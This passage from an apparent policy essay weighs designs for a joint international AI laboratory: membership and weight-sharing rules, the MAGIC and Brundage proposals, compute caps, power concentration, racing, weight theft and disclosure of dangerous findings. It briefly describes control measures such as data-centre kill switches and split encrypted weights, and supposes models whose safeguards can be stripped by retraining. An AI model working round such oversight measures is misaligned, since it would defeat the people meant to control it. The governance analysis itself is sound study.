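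A grant is the easiest form of support for a funder to end. American federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves the agency's priorities, if the terms of the award allow it. The university or non-profit normally keeps the equipment, though the agency can have a claim on its value. The government also has a right to use data produced with its money, which could plausibly include model weights. EuroHPC's rules are more favourable to researchers in one respect, because ownership of a supercomputer can pass after five years to the centre that hosts it. But a five-year-old machine is of little use to a centre that has no budget to run it.

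None of these arrangements was designed for model weights. ITER's members must give each other irrevocable, royalty-free licences to inventions from the project, and a member that withdraws keeps the rights it already has. If the same rule covered weights, a country could join, wait for a strong model, take a copy and leave. A ten-year minimum membership would discourage that, but it might also discourage countries from joining.

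The laboratory could keep all the weights on its own machines and let members use the models remotely. If a member left, its hospitals and ministries would lose access to models they relied on, so members would depend on the laboratory as much as they had on American companies. A fairer rule would let a departing member keep using models finished before it left, on the laboratory's servers and for a fixed period, while it found a replacement.

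The founders would also need a rule for closing the laboratory down. ITER will eventually hand its reactor to France to dismantle, along with a fund for the dismantling that ITER must build up while the reactor is running. A host that took over an AI laboratory's data centre in the same way could get every model stored there, unless the treaty required staff to remove the weights first.

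## Would a joint laboratory make AI development safer?

Even a joint laboratory with the right rules might not make anyone safer, because the danger may come from developers outside it. Its effect on those developers depends on whether the founders set it up to replace private frontier development with a single project, to compete at the frontier, or to do only safety research.

Advocates often defend one of these designs with arguments that apply only to another. For example, the argument that a joint laboratory would end the race between companies applies to a single project, but not to a European laboratory that trained its own frontier models, because that laboratory would be another competitor.

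### A single project and the ban behind it

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the strictest plan for a single project. One international organisation would have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid everyone else to carry out training runs above a set limit, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

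The laboratory would be one of the most secure sites in the world and would be cut off from the internet. It might be in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Its scientists would work in separate groups and could go to prison for leaking secrets. They would start with models about as capable as existing ones, built in ways that they could prove safe, and make them more capable only in small steps. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

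Nobody yet knows how to prove that a large general-purpose model is safe, so MAGIC might stop almost as soon as it started. The ban would then provide nearly all the safety, and the laboratory would mainly give countries a reason to accept it, since members would share the laboratory's medical and scientific discoveries. Miotti (2023) also drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision is the ban.

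The suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations is now very low. At the speeds and prices used earlier for EFAI, a run of that size takes about 700,000 H100 hours and costs $1.75 million. A testing laboratory with a thousand chips could finish it in a month, and EFAI could finish it in under three days. Governments would therefore have to watch anyone who could spend $2 million on computer time. Hausenloy and colleagues would have cloud companies block large runs, since these companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. But Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so they would be policing their own runs.

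The limit would also have to keep falling. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit in response. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms and ban any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

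Scher and colleagues think a joint project is too dangerous for now. They want the United States and China to lead a halt that could last decades, and they list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending it.

### Brundage's merged project

Brundage's proposal relies less on law. A group of companies and countries, small at first, would start by developing chips and data centres secure enough to protect model weights from the most capable governments. They would then work together on safety and agree on how much risk to accept. They would pool their resources to build AI well beyond human ability only after these steps, and would finally share it, often in weaker versions, with the rest of the world.

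Companies could join gradually. One might commit 1% of its compute, a rival might match it, and the first might then raise its commitment to 3%. Contracts could take effect only when enough companies had signed, so that none took the risk alone.

| What the plan needs | MAGIC | Brundage's merged project |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States | A ban on large training runs at home, and export controls on chips for countries that stay out | Leadership from an early stage, and help with security |
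| From China | The same ban, with checks by other members | Membership once the security work has built some trust |
| From the leading firms | An end to their largest training runs | Compute, tests of each other's models and, later, shared training methods |
| To deal with outsiders | A legal ban in every member state | A lead so large that cutting corners would not help them catch up |

Brundage's plan relies on the project's lead over outsiders, rather than a ban like MAGIC's, to allow time for safety research. The project could slow down if that research fell behind, but only until an outsider caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Pooling the American companies' chips and methods might extend that period, but a merged project without China would still have limited time to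 solve a hard safety problem.

Governments and companies are far from making these commitments. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The same month, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution to set standards. The United States, China, Britain and France were not represented, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

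Company staff have gone further than most governments. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). They wanted the means to slow down together later, but did not ask governments to merge their companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) notes that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both favour more state involvement but do not mention nationalisation.

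Competition law is an obstacle to a joint laboratory, as it is to a consortium. Felstead (2026) warns in Lawfare that it might stop American companies from agreeing even to a pause.

### Who would control the only project

A single project could reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk that a few people use AI to take power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good for this reason.

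Rival companies have the expertise to spot each other's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also compete to sell access to their models, which spreads the benefits. A single joint project would remove both of these checks and would probably become closely tied to the US government. Someone could also more easily train a model to secretly serve one person, because fewer outsiders could detect it. A government could write rules to prevent all this, but a project with enough power might ignore them.

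Forethought also doubts that a single Western project would make the race with China less intense. China might respond by merging its own efforts and trying harder to steal the project's model weights.

Brundage replies that development can happen in one place while many people share control over it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk to take. The most important decisions would need approval from more parties, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them, since they would have no rival project to protect. This would make it harder for the parties to agree openly to an abuse, but it would do less to stop an insider who already controlled the machines.

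Hausenloy and colleagues would open MAGIC to every country, though the plan's security rules would admit only a few to the most sensitive research. All members would join the ban on advanced AI development outside MAGIC and share the benefits, but most would have to trust a laboratory they couldn't inspect.

Forethought's 2026 plan for an international project has more practical protection. Leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each state would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the states would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. These safeguards are better than a promise, but half the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could seize the buildings and disconnect the switches. Splitting the weights also protects them less once the model is running, because the chips need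 the weights in usable form.

A project could also give people outside its management the power to stop its work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or refuse each new training run in a project under US government control. An international treaty could create a similar board for a joint laboratory. Its members would need secure jobs, since the board would offer little protection if governments could replace them at will.

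The seriousness of the objection depends partly on what would happen without a joint laboratory. A handful of companies already control the strongest models, and if one of them got far ahead, the result could be a single project without any of these safeguards. If several stayed close together, a merger would remove a check on power, and MAGIC would remove it by law for as long as the ban lasted.

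### One more competitor

A joint laboratory that competed with existing developers would avoid the worst concentration of power, but it could make the race worse. Developers already have a reason to do less safety testing, because testing takes time and each fears that a rival will reach a breakthrough first. Another rival would add to that pressure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should race, one of which is that another country is racing or soon will be. A public laboratory that set out to build frontier models would make that assumption more plausible to every other government.

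*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to do that research together.

There is good evidence that the leading companies feel this pressure. The July statement by their employees, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Companies can still slow down a little. OpenAI paused part of its frontier work in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, but within weeks it released GPT-6 Astra and announced a stronger model.

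None of this shows that a public laboratory well behind the leaders would add much pressure. DeepSeek is the best evidence that an outsider can do so. When the Chinese company released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, Altman responded that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. A European laboratory could have the same effect if it found an equally impressive shortcut, but probably not if it trained an average model two years late.

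Some scholars doubt that speed is the main danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. On that view, faster progress could make the world more stable. A joint laboratory that published its progress might reduce that uncertainty, but only about its own work.

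Supporters of a public competitor reply that a laboratory without shareholders could show companies safer ways to build AI. OpenAI's history is a discouraging precedent. It began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its research and put safety before profit. It then found that it needed investors to pay for compute, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google and others to rush out competing products. With steady public funding, a joint laboratory might not need investors, but its governments might be just as impatient for a product.

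Companies sometimes copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safeguards to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. The policies differed in how often models had to be tested. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI committed to testing for dangerous abilities each time effective compute (a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. A public laboratory could test which interval is short enough to catch problems in time. But Anthropic had influence partly because it was a serious rival, and companies are unlikely to adopt a safer method that makes their models slower or less useful unless a law requires it.

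Supporters also expect a laboratory to give its members bargaining power. The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* relies on this idea. It is plausible, because a country with a good model of its own loses less if a foreign supplier cuts it off, but there is little direct evidence for it yet. In October, Britain regained its early access to American models by lobbying, although it had no frontier model of its own.

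A co-author of a "CERN for AI" report writes in a comment on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, that they no longer favour a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier. They are also sceptical of strategies that rely on open models.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, proposes a middle course in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wants an open research commons with frontier-scale compute and access to the strongest models, but accepts that it would never match the companies' budgets. Having less money might push it towards methods the companies overlook. The commons would also let more researchers look for mistakes, which Konwinski considers the real source of safety in medicine and aviation. It would probably add less to the race than a laboratory that promised to beat OpenAI, though every competitor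 could use any more efficient training method it published.

### Another place to steal weights

Every organisation that holds a powerful model gives thieves another target. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may need their own government's help to stop well-resourced governments from stealing model weights.

A joint laboratory could get that help, but it would also have staff from many countries and possibly several sites. EFAI plans to use public supercomputers, which were built to serve thousands of scientists. In May 2020 intruders used stolen logins to break into research supercomputers in several European countries. Jülich, which now hosts JUPITER, was one of the centres that had to shut off outside access. Operators have had years to improve their defences since then, but a machine open to so many users is a poor place to store information that would be dangerous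 if stolen.

Merging all the projects would leave fewer places to attack. Forethought points out that a single project would also be a more valuable target, and that a very large one could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. It therefore finds the overall effect on security unclear.

For a laboratory weaker than its competitors, the risk of theft depends on what it makes. Nobody needs to steal EUROPA's model, because the consortium has promised to publish it, and a model no stronger than the best open ones would be of limited use to a thief. The risk is greatest if the laboratory succeeds, so its founders would need to pay for strong security before they knew whether its models would be worth stealing.

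### Whether safety research stays safe

A laboratory limited to safety research would add less to the race, provided its results did not also make models more capable. Some of the best-known safety work has had that effect. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI from human judgements, partly so that systems would do what people wanted. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. The method made models better behaved and far more useful, which brought in customers and investment.

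Hausenloy and colleagues describe a similar problem inside MAGIC. Its scientists might try to reduce reliance on large models that nobody understands by finding a way to get the same ability from smaller ones. If the method leaked, a company could apply it to its largest model and get a much more capable system. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that MAGIC should vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. Under a proposal for MAGIC published in TIME, the laboratory would release breakthroughs only after showing them to be safe.

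A ban on research that raises capability would also ban much safety work. Article VIII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models if they make those models more capable or more efficient. Read literally, the article would cover safety work such as training from human judgements.

Research on containing a model, monitoring what it does and responding to incidents gives a developer little help in building a stronger one. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agenda for safety research, has sections on monitoring, incident response and controlling highly capable systems, though none named for containment. A joint laboratory could begin with these subjects and publish most of its work. It would have to be more careful with tests of dangerous abilities, because a detailed test for skill at cyberattacks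 can also serve as training material.

No rule can determine in advance whether every result should be published. The laboratory would need reviewers to judge how much a paper would help people make AI safe and how much it would help them make AI more powerful. Some reviewers should come from outside the laboratory, since scientists want to publish their own discoveries and security officials tend to want to withhold results.

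PYMNTS summarises a proposal to run a joint AI laboratory under rules like those of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. The comparison is useful for deciding who gets access and how to plan for emergencies. It fails on leaks, because nobody can recall model weights once strangers have copied them, whereas health authorities can sometimes contain an outbreak.

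### When a finding is unwelcome

Suppose the laboratory discovers that anyone can remove the safeguards from a member company's model with an hour of retraining. The company would like to keep that quiet, but the public has a strong interest in knowing. Now suppose it discovers that a model can break into the control systems of power stations. Publishing the details would help attackers, so there is a good reason to keep them secret.

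The laboratory needs to disclose safety flaws but keep security risks confidential, so a company could hide an embarrassing flaw by calling it a security risk. How the laboratory handles the two cases would depend on its legal form.

| Form | A flaw that harms a member's product | A newly discovered dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Staff can publish if the treaty protects them from instructions, but the company's home state may claim a security exception | Governments can prepare together, though one of them might use the discovery for an attack |
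| Company consortium | The owner can fix it quickly, but all the owners have reasons to keep it quiet | Rival developers can check their own models at once, but governments may hear late |
| Public agency | No company has a vote, but the developer can refuse access to its next model | The government can warn its own services and classify the details, so other countries may never hear |

A treaty body with protected staff looks best for exposing a flawed product. When an AI system has a dangerous ability, a public agency can act fastest within its own country, but that does little to help a power company abroad. A consortium is best placed to get a fault repaired, because its owners employ the people who can repair it.

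The fixed period suggested earlier for consortia, in which developers repair flaws before they are published, would suit all three forms. Google's security researchers normally allow software makers 90 days. Giving an independent panel sole power to extend the deadline would prevent a company from delaying publication by claiming a security risk. The panel could publish a warning straight away and hold back the instructions for an attack. A repair period works best for models that a company runs on its own servers, because a developer can't repair copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. For downloaded models, the panel would have to decide whether a warning would help users more than attackers.

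Staff also need a way to object when their managers ignore a finding. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel that must settle each complaint as well as record it, with a representative for employees who want to stay anonymous. For emergencies, the model is CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A joint laboratory would have to warn many governments at once, and its members would need to agree beforehand whether to warn countries outside the laboratory too.
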